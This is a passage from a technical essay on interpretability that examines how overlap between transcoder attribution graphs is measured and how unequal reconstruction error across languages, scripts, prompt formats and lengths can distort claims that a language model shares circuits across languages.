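IoU = |F_A ∩ F_B| / |F_A ∪ F_B|

Lindsey and colleagues calculated the feature overlap between paragraphs and their translations. For each layer and pair of languages, they divided the number of features active somewhere in both texts by the number active somewhere in either.

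Replacing the features in this formula with edges gives the edge IoU. Feldhus and colleagues removed token positions, calculated both versions, and described the edge version as stricter. In Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, the circuits for different judging tasks had largely the same components but overlapped less in the connections between them.

*Circuit Compositions* (2024) also reports the fraction of the smaller circuit that lies within the larger one, called IoM. IoM can be much higher than IoU when one graph is bigger than the other. If a transcoder has 200 active features on the English prompt and 80 on the French one, and all 80 are among the 200, the IoU is 0.40 and the IoM is 1.0.

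None of these measures accounts for how much a feature or edge matters. Suppose two graphs share three features that carry 90 per cent of the influence in each, and each graph also has 25 minor features of its own. The IoU is 3/53, or about 0.06. If the graphs instead share 50 minor features that carry 10 per cent of the influence in each, and each has three important features of its own, the IoU is 50/56, or about 0.89.

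An influence-weighted measure corrects for this. Take the normalised edge from s to t, multiply it by the influence of t on the output, and divide by the total influence:

w(s→t) = I_t M_t,s / Σ_t I_t

Since the edges entering each node add up to 1, all these weights together also add up to 1. In the four-edge graph used earlier to explain completeness, the weights are about 0.25 for token → feature, 0.16 for error A → feature, 0.41 for feature → output and 0.18 for error B → output. The two edges that do not come from error nodes, which I will call named edges here, add up to 0.66, the graph's completeness score. The weighted overlap of two graphs is the sum, over the named edges, of the smaller of the two weights:

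O = Σ_e min(w_A(e), w_B(e))

The measures treat error nodes differently:

| Measure | Role of the error nodes |
|---|---|
| Feature IoU | None |
| Edge IoU | None, or matched by layer and position |
| Weighted overlap, error kept | Part of each graph's total, but never part of the overlap |
| Weighted overlap, error dropped | None, because the named edges are rescaled to add up to 1 |

A program could easily make the mistake of matching error nodes by layer and position. An error node's label gives only its place in the model, so two nodes labelled "error, layer 12, final token" would count as shared even if their vectors had nothing in common.

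When the prompts are in different languages, the outgoing edges of *small* and *petit* can't match unless the researcher pairs the two by hand, because they are different tokens at different positions. The calculations below assume this pairing.

Even the weighted measure depends on how well a feature's influence indicates its function. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) grouped the features of Gemma-2-2B by concept and replaced those for one American state with those for Texas. The predicted capital changed to Austin for 40 of 49 states. When they chose features only for their high influence, the swap worked for at most 6 states, even though those features had more total influence. Two graphs could therefore share most of their influence and still differ in the features that determine the particular answer.

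### The argument in four premises

With these measures, the reasoning from graphs to model can be set out as follows:

1. The graphs for the two prompts overlap.
2. Each graph describes the local replacement model on its own prompt.
3. A named feature stands for the same computation on both prompts.
4. The unexplained parts of the graphs are negligible, or they are alike too.

The conclusion is that the underlying model uses a shared mechanism for both prompts. Each premise can be false, and even if all were true, the conclusion would need further support.

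### When an overlap is large

Whether two graphs overlap depends partly on which features a researcher counts. For their three antonym prompts, in English, French and Chinese, Lindsey and colleagues labelled 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 (74 per cent) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37 per cent) appeared in all three pruned graphs. Pruning removes active features that have little influence, so the second figure understates how many have some effect on all three prompts.

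Thresholds also differ between studies. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* keeps 95 per cent of the edge effect, while Ameisen and colleagues keep about 98 per cent by default. Edge IoUs from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

A number like 0.37 also needs a baseline. Lindsey and colleagues compared translated paragraphs with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, which shows how much overlap occurs without shared meaning. For an antonym prompt, a closer comparison would be *A synonym of "small" is "*. Its graph should contain many of the same features for quotation marks, adjectives and size, so any overlap with the French antonym graph can't be evidence of a shared procedure for finding opposites.

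At the top of the scale, even two circuits for the same task may not reach an overlap of 1.0. Feldhus and colleagues split the data for each task in half and traced a circuit on each half. In Gemma-3-12B, the overlap between halves was at least as large as the overlap between tasks, so they could rule out too small a sample as the source of the shared part. A single prompt can't be split this way, but an English paraphrase of the English prompt could serve the same purpose. If the paraphrase's overlap with the original is only 0.6, then an overlap of 0.55 for the French prompt is high.

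Overlap also depends on the depth from which each graph is traced. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared two attribution graphs for each prompt, one traced from a measure of truthfulness and the other from a measure of reasoning. They overlapped noticeably only when both were traced from similar depths in the model. On average, they shared fewer than about 40 features at any given layer, while by the final layers some 460 features appeared only in the reasoning graph and 250 only in the truthfulness graph. The IoU in those layers was therefore about 0.05 at most. Both graphs were for the same prompt, so a change of wording or language can't have caused the difference.

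In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Jermyn and Gurnee report that the feature IoU between translations rises with text length. They considered whether longer texts collect more spurious activations, including some due to imperfections in the feature dictionary, or whether the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text. To test this, they measured the overlap between the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then between the last sentences, which are of similar length on average. The last sentences overlapped more than the first when the paragraphs were translations, and less when they were unrelated. Both results fit the idea that the model's representation becomes richer and more specific.

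The comparison is evidence against the explanation that spurious activations accumulate because there is more text. It doesn't rule out that the transcoder reconstructs better later in a paragraph. With less error, more of the specific features would appear in the later sentences, which would increase the overlap between translations and reduce it between unrelated texts. Ruling this out would also require measuring the error in the first and last sentences.

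### Two prompts mean two substitutes

Each graph describes, by construction, the local replacement model for its own prompt. This premise is the easiest part of the argument to misread. Comparing an English graph with a French one means comparing two substitutes for the original model, each with its own constants.

Both substitute models give exactly the underlying model's answer, but this agreement does not add to the evidence for a shared mechanism. They would give the same answer even if the transcoder had no active features, and the two graphs would then have no features in common.

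Another gap arises because attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they do not show effects that work by changing where attention heads attend. In the French antonym graph, Lindsey and colleagues found that the step from the antonym features to the largeness features seems to work this way, and they drew it as a dotted line. This is arguably the most important step in finding an opposite. Two graphs could match on every edge and both omit it, and even a completeness score of 1.0 would not reveal the omission.

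Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al. reply to such objections better by offering graphs as hypotheses to be tested by interventions on the underlying model, which is a sensible use of them. Before those interventions, how much an overlap should raise confidence in a shared mechanism depends on how often the same overlap would occur without one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a high overlap appears in 90 per cent of cases with a shared mechanism and 60 per cent of cases without one. Someone who started at 50 per cent confidence should then move to 60 per cent. If the second figure were 10 per cent, they should move to 90 per cent. A measure that leaves out the error nodes probably makes the first situation more likely, because it misses differences hidden in the error.

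Selecting prompts with readable graphs can also exaggerate how much two prompts have in common. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A comparison needs two readable graphs, and if success on each prompt were independent, only about one pair in 16 would have them. Success on matched prompts is probably correlated, which would make the proportion of readable pairs higher. But the readable pairs are likely to be those for which the transcoder has good features in both languages, and these may also be the pairs that share the most features. Pairs whose differences lie in the error nodes are easier to discard as failures.

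### Whether a shared feature does the same work

It is reasonable to treat a feature as the same thing on two prompts because its encoder and decoder vectors are fixed. On both prompts, it detects the same direction in the residual stream and adds the same vector to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation. The weight of a direct connection between two features at one token position is also the same on every prompt.

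The part of an edge that runs through attention depends on the prompt. A "small" feature at the word *petit* can affect the final token only if some attention head carries its output there. If the heads attend differently in the English prompt, the same two features can have a strong edge in one graph and almost none in the other. This is one reason two prompts can activate the same features but connect them differently.

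A feature's meaning can also have several parts. One of the Texas features in Lindsey and colleagues' work activates on text about law and government in Texas. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the legal part hardly matters, though it could be crucial for answering a question about a Texan court. The feature would appear in the graphs for both prompts under the label "Texas", but for different reasons.

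How a feature became active also matters. In the made-up antonym example from earlier, the "largeness" feature had the same activation on both prompts, but error nodes supplied a tenth of its input in English and seven tenths in French. The two graphs show that the model represents largeness on both prompts, but not that it activated the feature in the same way.

The opposite error is also possible. A transcoder may have one feature for a concept in English text and another for the same concept in French, an example of feature splitting, and the graphs will then look different. Grouping such features by hand under one label partly corrects for this.

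### How much the error can hide

Suppose every shared feature has the same function on both prompts. The size of the error still limits what a given overlap can show. The figures below are hypothetical. In each graph the influence-weighted edges sum to 1, and "true overlap" means the overlap we would find if we could name every part of the error.

Suppose both graphs have a completeness of 0.80 and share named edges worth 0.72. Each then has named edges worth 0.08 that the other lacks, and error worth 0.20. If neither graph's error overlaps with the other's error or named edges, the true overlap is 0.72. If the two errors hide exactly the same steps, the true overlap is 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92.

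It can be higher still, because the transcoder may capture a step on one prompt and miss it on the other. The 0.08 named only in English could be hidden in the French error, and the 0.08 named only in French could be hidden in the English error. That leaves 0.12 of error in each graph, which could also be the same. The true overlap is then 0.72 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 1.0. In general, with completeness scores C_A and C_B and a measured overlap O, the true overlap lies between

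O and min(1, O + (1 − C_A) + (1 − C_B))

So two graphs can have a large overlap and completeness that would count as good, while the prompts share anywhere from 72 per cent to all of their computation. The lower limit depends on the shared features playing the same role in both prompts. If some do not, the true overlap can be lower.

These limits also assume that the weights are fixed. An error node has no inputs, so identifying what it contains would add new steps upstream of it, which the two prompts might or might not share. Those steps would also change the influence of earlier nodes, which would change the weights. The range of 0.72 to 1.0 therefore covers only the uncertainty about edges already in the graph.

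Reconstruction error can make a shared mechanism look like two different ones. Suppose the model carries out exactly the same computation on an English prompt and a French one, but the transcoder captures 0.80 of it in English and 0.50 in French. Suppose also that the transcoder captures each step either completely or not at all. The measured overlap can't exceed 0.50, because the French graph has no more named edges to match, and it reaches 0.50 only if every step captured in French was also captured in English. If the transcoder misses different steps in the two languages, the overlap can be as low as 0.30.

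Dropping the error and rescaling the rest doesn't fix this. The shared edges make up all of the French graph's named edges but only 0.50/0.80 of the English graph's, so the overlap rises to at most 0.625. Rescaling gives the right answer of 1.0 only if the transcoder captures the same proportion of every step within each graph (half in French, four fifths in English), and there is no general reason to expect that.

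Leaving error out of the total can produce false sameness. Suppose 0.40 of the computation is named and common to both prompts, and the other 0.60 is completely different but hidden in the error nodes. After rescaling, the two graphs are identical, so the overlap and the feature IoU are both 1.0, although the true overlap is 0.40. If the error had stayed in the total, the measured overlap would have been 0.40, and a reader would have seen that 60 per cent was missing.

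Keeping the error in the total makes this kind of false sameness less likely but false difference more likely. Dropping it has the opposite effects, though it only partly corrects false difference. It is best to report the overlap with the error kept, along with both completeness scores, so that readers can calculate the range themselves.

The range is wider for the graphs people actually compare. At the default pruning setting, one graph from Ameisen and colleagues had a completeness of 0.70, so even a perfect match between two such graphs would guarantee only 0.70. Labelled diagrams cover less. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Birardi and Paulo cite a human-made diagram for Gemma-2-2B with 21 features in five groups. Its completeness is 0.70, but only 0.30 of the influence from the input tokens to the output passes through its groups, so two such diagrams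 could match in every group and still leave 70 per cent of the influence uncompared. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method put 458 features into eight groups and reached 0.83 and 0.53 on the same two measures.

### Why error is a confounder

Reconstruction error can confound a comparison between prompts because it can change with whatever the researcher varies. For example, switching a prompt from English to Japanese may change the model's mechanism, which would change the overlap between the graphs. The switch may also change the reconstruction error, which would change the overlap even if the mechanism stayed the same. This is a bigger problem than an error that is the same for every prompt, which would blur all comparisons about equally.

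Suppose a study finds a weighted overlap of 0.70 between English and French and 0.45 between English and Japanese. The completeness scores are 0.80 for English, 0.78 for French and 0.50 for Japanese. If each transcoded step is again either captured or missed as a whole, the highest possible overlap is 0.78 with French and 0.50 with Japanese, so both pairs reach about 90 per cent of their maximum. The true overlap could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.0 with French and from 0.45 to 1.0 with Japanese, so these results don't establish which language shares more with English.

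Averaging over more prompts removes differences that vary randomly from prompt to prompt, but if the transcoder is consistently worse on Japanese, the average will still have that bias.

One possible objection is that the error is the same kind of thing on both prompts, perhaps a background of rare features that the transcoder never learned, and should therefore cancel out. Researchers could at least partly test this by checking whether the error vectors from the two prompts point in similar directions. However, similar directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar effects. The error vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but a later feature that reads only the first coordinate receives 1 from each. The vectors (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a feature that reads only the second coordinate receives 0.5 from one and −0.5 from the other.

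Comparing the outgoing edges of the error nodes is better, since these edges measure the effect on particular features. If error nodes in both graphs raise "largeness" by the same amount and don't affect other features, then the missing parts play a similar role at that point. But the edges don't show how the model produced those parts. One could come from a lookup of the word *small* and the other from the phrase *le contraire de*, and the edges would look the same.

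### Overlap among the model's own parts

Even if all four premises held and the error were zero, the two graphs would share features and connections, but we would still have to show that the underlying model uses the same parts or the same algorithm. Studies that trace circuits through attention heads and MLPs give an idea of how weak the link between overlapping graphs and a shared mechanism can be. These studies don't use transcoders, so reconstruction error doesn't affect them.

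Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for subnetworks of GPT-2 that could do a task with all other connections set to zero. Each test sentence named two people and broke off where one was giving something to the other, as in *Anna and Paul sat down, and Paul handed a book to*, and the task was to supply the recipient's name. After finding one such subnetwork, they searched for another, penalising reuse of the first one's connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an IoU of 4.1 per cent, which is close to what chance would give. Yet both got every test sentence right.

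Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many valid circuits for one task. Their method deliberately reduced the overlap between two subnetworks and ran each with the rest of the model switched off, so the result does not show that GPT-2 normally uses one on some sentences and the other on the rest. But it does mean that low overlap between two extracted circuits is only weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms.

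High or moderate overlap is not conclusive either. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared two fast methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small. Both methods' circuits contained most of the components of reference circuits, but on many tasks one method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better. In *Circuit Compositions*, the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting items overlapped more than most, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 against a usual 0.20 to 0.30, but they did worse than other circuits on tasks other than their own.

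*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for variants of the same task and found average edge overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits for two variants of an entity-tracking task had an overlap of 0.46. The first variant's circuit scored 96 per cent for faithfulness on the second variant, where the second's own circuit scored 108 per cent. The second variant's circuit scored 39 per cent on the first, where the first's own circuit scored 93 per cent. IoU gives a single figure for both directions, so it can't show whether, for example, an English circuit handles French prompts much better than the French circuit handles English ones.

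### Claims that survive a large error

Some claims about two prompts hold up even when much of each graph is error, and the most secure is that a given feature is active on both. In the local replacement model, the added error terms restore the true residual stream at every layer, so a feature's activation is computed from the underlying model's own vectors. If the "small" feature is active on *small* and on *petit*, the model's vectors at both words have a large enough component in that feature's encoder direction, even if the transcoder reconstructs the layer's output badly. This shows what the model represents, but is little evidence of what the model then does with it. For weak activations, even the feature's label is doubtful, since these often have several unrelated meanings, as Ameisen and colleagues note.

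Comparisons within the same pair of languages are fairly safe too. If French and English translations share many more features than unrelated French and English paragraphs do, a general weakness of the transcoder in French can't explain the difference, because it affects both the translations and the unrelated paragraphs. This baseline doesn't justify comparing French with Japanese, or one model with another, unless the errors are also similar.

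A researcher can also claim a minimum amount of sharing, such as "at least 40 per cent of the weighted inputs are common to both graphs". The overlap is a lower bound only if the total includes the error and the shared features play the same role on both prompts. Lindsey and colleagues describe the generalisation they find across prompts as "only a lower bound" because of feature splitting, where two different features may contribute to the same mechanism and counting shared features misses some of the sharing. This reasoning is correct for splitting, but an IoU between features leaves the error out of the total, which can overstate the overlap. In the example of false sameness, the IoU was 1.0 when the true overlap was 0.40.

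## How error differs between languages, scripts and prompt formats

Unequal reconstruction error can distort a comparison between two languages. There are several reasons to expect error to differ between languages, scripts and prompt formats, but very few measurements. The main texts of the transcoder studies cited here contain no table of error by language, script or prompt format for matched prompts, though an appendix or the documentation of an open transcoder collection may have one. The case for unequal error therefore rests on how researchers train transcoders, on one prompt with scrambled spelling, and on indirect results, mostly from sparse autoencoders.

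### The training mix and the size of the dictionary

A transcoder minimises its average loss over the training text, so each language counts in proportion to its share of the tokens. If p_g is the share of language g and L_g is the average loss on it, the total is

L = Σ_g p_g L_g

Suppose that 95 per cent of the tokens are English and 1 per cent are Arabic, and that the transcoder has room for one more feature. A feature for some rare English concept would be active on 1 in 10,000 English tokens. One for an Arabic concept would be active on 1 in 1,000 Arabic tokens. Either would reduce the squared error by 5 whenever it is active. The average gains are:

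- English feature: 0.95 × 0.0001 × 5 = 0.000475
- Arabic feature: 0.01 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.00005

Training favours the English feature by almost ten to one, even though the Arabic concept is ten times as common within its own language. The computation that the Arabic feature would have captured becomes part of the reconstruction error.

Many transcoders probably have this bias to some degree. Draye and colleagues trained theirs on mostly English web pages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* instead sampled five languages equally, to keep features from favouring a dominant language. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't tell us how large the bias would otherwise have been. Equal numbers of tokens can also contain different amounts of content. If a typical sentence takes 10 tokens in English and 18 in Arabic, a million tokens contain 100,000 English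 sentences but only about 56,000 Arabic ones.

Features that work across languages should reduce the imbalance. If the model represents largeness with the same direction in English and Arabic, English text can train the feature for both. The shortfall is likely to be worst for things specific to one language, such as its word endings or idioms.

A larger dictionary leaves more room for rare concepts but makes prompts harder to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grew. A bigger transcoder might therefore have less error on Arabic but more feature splitting between English and Arabic, which would lower the overlap for a reason other than error.

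### Words in pieces

Tokenizers split words into several tokens more often in some languages than in others. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports that Arabic words often break into small fragments even with a tokenizer built from equal amounts of text in five languages, and much of the computation in the first layers then goes into reassembling them.

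Splitting text into more tokens automatically adds error nodes to the graph. In graphs of Ameisen and colleagues' research model, an 18-token prompt has 306 error nodes and a 10-token prompt has 170. The number of error nodes therefore reflects prompt length more than transcoder quality.

Splitting words into fragments may also change what the errors contain. A fragment of two or three letters can occur in hundreds of words, so it appears often in the training text, and the transcoder may reconstruct most of the MLP's response to it. But the step that combines fragments into a particular word happens only when that word appears, and a feature for that step has to compete with features for everything else in the training text. The average error per token could therefore be low in Arabic even if the transcoder fails to reconstruct the step where the model recognises the word.

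Engels and colleagues found that, for autoencoders, the token's identity predicts error size well in the first few layers. This is consistent with fragments having more error than whole words, but doesn't establish it. Testing this claim would require comparing errors at the last token of each word with errors at the earlier fragments, in several languages.

### Chat templates

People usually train a transcoder on web text and then use it to study a model that receives its input in a chat template, with special markers around each message. These markers and the alternating turns of a conversation are rare on ordinary web pages.

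Ameisen and colleagues trained the CLT for their research model, 18L, only on pretraining text, and 18L itself was not finetuned. They trained the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a mix of pretraining and finetuning data. Haiku's CLT had the higher reconstruction error, but the models and transcoders differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text.

A closer test comes from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, the study that trained a classifier to spot faulty reasoning steps from their graphs. Its transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first learned from 10 billion tokens of web text. The researchers then trained a second version for one more pass through a collection of real chatbot conversations, with the model's own chat markers added. They compared the two versions by AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a random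 faulty step as more suspicious than a random correct one:

| Task | Web text only | With chat data |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 91.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems in words) | 70.2 | 72.0 |

The researchers saw no consistent improvement. They note that this agrees with Kissane and others' finding that autoencoders trained on a base model can also reconstruct the activations of its chat version. But the classifier's accuracy is only an indirect sign of reconstruction error, so the extra training could have reduced the error on chat markers without helping the classifier. All three tasks also used the chat template, so the experiment can't compare a question inside the template with the same question outside it.

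The study's tables give the classifier's performance but not error-node influence by task, so they offer only indirect evidence of how error varies. Removing the group of inputs that includes error-node influence lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 92.5 to 88.3, a bigger drop than removing either of the other groups caused. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0 on GSM8K, where 50 is chance, and one trained on GSM8K scored 55.1 on arithmetic. The graph statistics that go with a faulty step evidently differ from task to task. Error may be one of them, but activation strengths and the number of active features may also differ.

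### Scrambled spelling

The best direct evidence that a prompt's form can greatly increase error comes from a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. In its attribution graph, error nodes obscured what had activated the refusal features.

The random capitals may have added to the difficulty. In another example from *Circuit Tracing*, the tokenizer represents capitals with a "caps lock" token followed by lowercase letters. If Haiku's tokenizer does the same, mixed capitals add tokens and break up words that would otherwise be whole.

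Suppose the graph for the same request in normal spelling ran from features for the harmful parts of the request to the refusal features. The model might have recovered the meaning of the scrambled words and refused for the same reason, in which case the mechanism is largely shared. Or it might have refused because heavily disguised text is itself suspicious. The scrambled version's graph is compatible with both explanations, because the part that would distinguish them is in the error nodes. Low feature overlap between the two prompts would not distinguish them either, since the missing features would lower the overlap in both cases.

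This is one prompt, and an extreme one. A missing accent or an unusual line break needn't have anything like the same effect.

### Prompt length

Length affects the error even when the language and format stay the same. The model has little context at the start of a text, and some features become active only later, so the error may change as the text goes on. This could have happened in Jermyn and Gurnee's translated paragraphs.

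The software can also omit a larger share of the active features from longer prompts. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* uses transcoders that keep up to 128 features active in each of 32 layers, or up to 4,096 per token, and limits each graph to 4,096 feature nodes. A 10-token prompt can therefore keep only about a tenth of its active features, and an 18-token prompt about an eighteenth. The loss of influence is smaller than these fractions imply, because the software keeps the most influential features, but the limit still removes more from the longer prompt. If the omitted features count as error, as in Ameisen and colleagues' procedure for long prompts, the longer prompt will appear to have more error even if the transcoder reconstructs both equally well.

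The token that marks the start of a sequence can cause a similar problem. The reasoning study excluded this token's activations from training because they made training unstable, so its transcoders never learned to reconstruct them. One badly reconstructed position affects an average over 10 tokens more than an average over 1,000.

Translating a prompt changes its length as well as its language, so the effects of the two on error are hard to separate. The tenth token of an English sentence may be its last word, while the tenth token of the Arabic version falls about halfway through. Comparing errors at that position would mean comparing a finished sentence with an unfinished one.

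### Measurements on multilingual prompts

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used sparse autoencoders to study when a model settles on the content of its answer and when it settles on the language. Their tasks were translation and reading comprehension. They measured the autoencoders' fidelity on these prompts, which they define as

fidelity = 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the vector in the residual stream and ĥ is its reconstruction. The normalised error used so far squares the lengths, so an error vector one tenth as long as h gives a fidelity of 0.90 but a normalised error of only 1 per cent. The last column below makes that conversion, which is approximate because the fidelities are averages:

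| Autoencoders | Underlying model | Fidelity | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.2 to 1% |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.45 to 0.73 | 7 to 30% |
| Llama-Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 to 0.55 | 20 to 55% |

The ranges cover layers rather than languages, so they don't show whether Kashmiri had more error than Hindi. They also apply only to the last token of the prompt. In the translation task this was always the colon after the name of the target language, and in the reading task it was the end of the word that prompts the answer. Using the last token makes positions comparable across prompts, but it leaves out the foreign words, where the causes described above would have most of their effect.

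Fidelity differed so much between models that Qian and Scherrer had to skip one test on Llama, where it was too low. A result that holds on Gemma but not on Llama may therefore reflect a difference between the autoencoders rather than between the models.

These percentages are not comparable with those for transcoders, because an autoencoder's error is relative to the whole residual stream and a transcoder's is relative to one MLP's output. If an MLP adds a vector one tenth as long as the residual stream, an autoencoder error one tenth as long as the residual stream is as long as the MLP's entire output.

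### Small errors and the difference between languages

Even the excellent fidelity on Gemma hid a problem. Qian and Scherrer paired translation tasks the model did well with ones it did badly, and subtracted the average activation for one task from that for the other. When the successful task was translation into English, adding this difference at the last token from around layer 16 made the model write mostly in English instead of the language it should have used.

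They then measured how much of the difference the autoencoder's features could express. They took the 50 most relevant features and calculated the share of the difference that the best combination of their decoder directions explained. This share was 0.80 at layer 13, but only 0.48 at layer 15 and 0.54 at layer 16, where the switch begins to work. By layer 17 it was back up to 0.76. Doubling the number of features raised the share at layer 15 only to 0.54.

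For closely related languages, by contrast, the top 50 features at layers 24 and 25 explained 0.91 to 0.95 of the difference between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and between Ukrainian and Russian. The dictionary thus represented some distinctions between languages much better than others, even though its overall fidelity was high throughout.

A low share doesn't prove that the rest was in the reconstruction error, since it could have been spread over many weaker features. But Qian and Scherrer also tried to switch the language by changing small sets of features that they had checked by hand. The output was in English only 0 to 5 per cent of the time, the same as without any change, while full activation vectors produced English in 76 to 97 per cent of cases. The selected features therefore didn't capture what was needed to switch the language.

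A small reconstruction error can matter a lot when comparing two prompts, because subtracting their activations removes the large part they have in common. Suppose both activations have length 100 and both error vectors have length 5, for a fidelity of 0.95. If the activations differ by a vector of length 10, and the errors point in opposite directions, then the errors also differ by a vector of length 10. The error could therefore account for the entire difference between the prompts, although each error vector is only a twentieth as long as its activation.

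The same arithmetic applies to transcoders. Anyone comparing prompts in two languages should therefore measure the error in the difference as well as the error on each prompt:

difference error = ‖e_A − e_B‖² / ‖y_A − y_B‖²

Here y_A and y_B are the true MLP outputs at matching positions in the two prompts, and e_A and e_B are the transcoder's error vectors. A value near zero means the features account for almost all of the difference at that layer. The value can exceed 1 if the errors differ more than the outputs do.

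### Ten tokens of English and eighteen of Arabic

Which language has more error depends on the unit. In a made-up example, a sentence has 10 tokens in English and 18 in Arabic. At one layer, each MLP output has a squared length of 100 in English and 60 in Arabic, and the squared error averages 15 per token in English and 10 in Arabic. English has more error per token, but Arabic has more over the whole sentence (180 versus 150) and relative to the squared length of the output (about 17% versus 15%).

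| Measure | English | Arabic | More error in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error over the whole sentence | 150 | 180 | Arabic |
| Squared error per token | 15 | 10 | English |
| Normalised error | 15% | 16.7% | Arabic, slightly |
| Share of graph influence from error nodes | 20% | 14% or 46% | Either |

Reconstruction error is nearly equal in Arabic and English after normalising for the number of tokens and the length of their vectors. Without normalisation, total error per sentence is higher in Arabic only because there are more tokens, while error per token is higher in English only because the vectors are longer.

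The last row takes a little more explanation. Suppose that the English error is the same at every token, and that error nodes supply 20 per cent of the influence on the answer. In Arabic, suppose that the transcoder does well on 12 tokens, with a squared error of 4 each, and badly on the other 6, with 22 each. (The total is still 180.) Error nodes supply 10 per cent of the influence that comes from the 12 good tokens and 50 per cent of the influence that comes from the 6 bad ones. If 90 per cent of the total influence comes from the good tokens, the share from error nodes is

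0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14

If 90 per cent comes from the bad tokens, the share is

0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.46

The same reconstruction errors could make the Arabic graph more complete than the English one or much less complete. It is more likely to be much less complete if the badly reconstructed tokens are the ones where the model finishes recognising each word.

The averaging method also affects the comparison. Suppose both sentences begin with a special start token whose output has a squared length of 10,000 and a squared error of 100. Dividing the total error by the total squared length now gives a pooled error of 2.3 per cent in English and 2.5 per cent in Arabic, because the start token dominates both sums. Averaging the individual tokens' error percentages gives 13.7 and 15.8 per cent. Reporting only the pooled error could make a poor transcoder look excellent in both languages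 and hide most of the gap between them.

The best of these measures for judging the transcoder is the normalised error at each layer, excluding the start token, along with its range across tokens. The share of influence from error nodes is more relevant when deciding how far to trust a comparison between two graphs. But that share depends on the kind of transcoder, as we saw with the telephone prompt, so both graphs should come from the same transcoder, with the same pruning and the same limit on nodes.

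Ameisen and colleagues have published graphs for at least one suitable pair. Their list of test prompts includes *Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of* and the French *Fait: Michael Jordan joue au*, each with a CLT graph and a per-layer graph, but the list gives no scores. Scores for a few hundred such pairs, in languages with different scripts, would help answer the question more than any of the indirect evidence.

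### A weak transcoder or a weak model

Most language models perform worse in some languages than in others, and this can look like a failure of the transcoder. When Qian and Scherrer asked Gemma 3 4B to translate into Kashmiri, its translations averaged 0.13 on a quality scale where good ones approach 1. Language identification software labelled 91.8 per cent of the translations from English as Hindi. The software may sometimes confuse the two languages, but the low quality suggests that the model often didn't produce proper Kashmiri. A perfect transcoder would show how the model arrives at this poor output. The resulting graph might differ greatly from one for a good English translation, but that difference would come from the model and not from reconstruction error.

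Qian and Scherrer also studied such weaknesses without an autoencoder. They took reading questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the activation at the last token from the successful run into the failing run. At layer 17 this raised accuracy to 0.71, while an activation from a different question gave only 0.26, about chance. The later layers could evidently produce the right answer once they received the right information. The failing run lacked that information, and its failure did not involve a dictionary of features.

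Some measures of transcoder quality, such as top-1 agreement, don't separate transcoder error from low confidence in the underlying model. Suppose the underlying model's logit for "big" is 3 above the next candidate in English, but its logit for the right Arabic word is only 0.5 above. If the transcoder's errors reduce both gaps by 1 logit, the replacement model still has the same top token as the underlying model in English but not in Arabic, even though the errors are equally large in both languages.

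Loss recovered, a common measure for sparse autoencoders, has a similar flaw. It compares the model's prediction loss with three versions of a layer: the original, the reconstruction, and one set to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose that setting the layer to zero gives a loss of 8 in both languages. In English, the original loss is 2.0 and the transcoder's reconstruction raises it to 2.4, so the measure is 5.6/6, or 93 per cent. In a language where the original loss is 6.0, the reconstruction raises it by the same 0.4, to 6.4, but the measure is 1.6/2, or 80 per cent. These losses are per token, so an increase of 0.4 adds up to 4 over a 10-token sentence and 7.2 over an 18-token one.

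A fairer comparison uses only prompts that the underlying model answers correctly, and about equally confidently, in both languages. If the normalised error is still higher in Arabic, the transcoder may have been trained on too little Arabic, or the model's computation in Arabic may be harder to express with a few active features. Training another transcoder of the same size and sparsity on more Arabic text would help distinguish these explanations. If the Arabic error falls to the English level, the training mix was the main problem. If it hardly changes, the second explanation is more likely.

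## Published claims of circuits shared across languages

In its public account of the first attribution-graph results, Anthropic asked whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or whether the model has a core that serves every language. Researchers have since used transcoder features to look for a shared core in one commercial model and in several small models trained for the purpose, and they found a good deal of sharing. None of them published the reconstruction error for each language, so the credibility of each claim depends mostly on whether the researchers also intervened on the underlying model.

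### Three antonym prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

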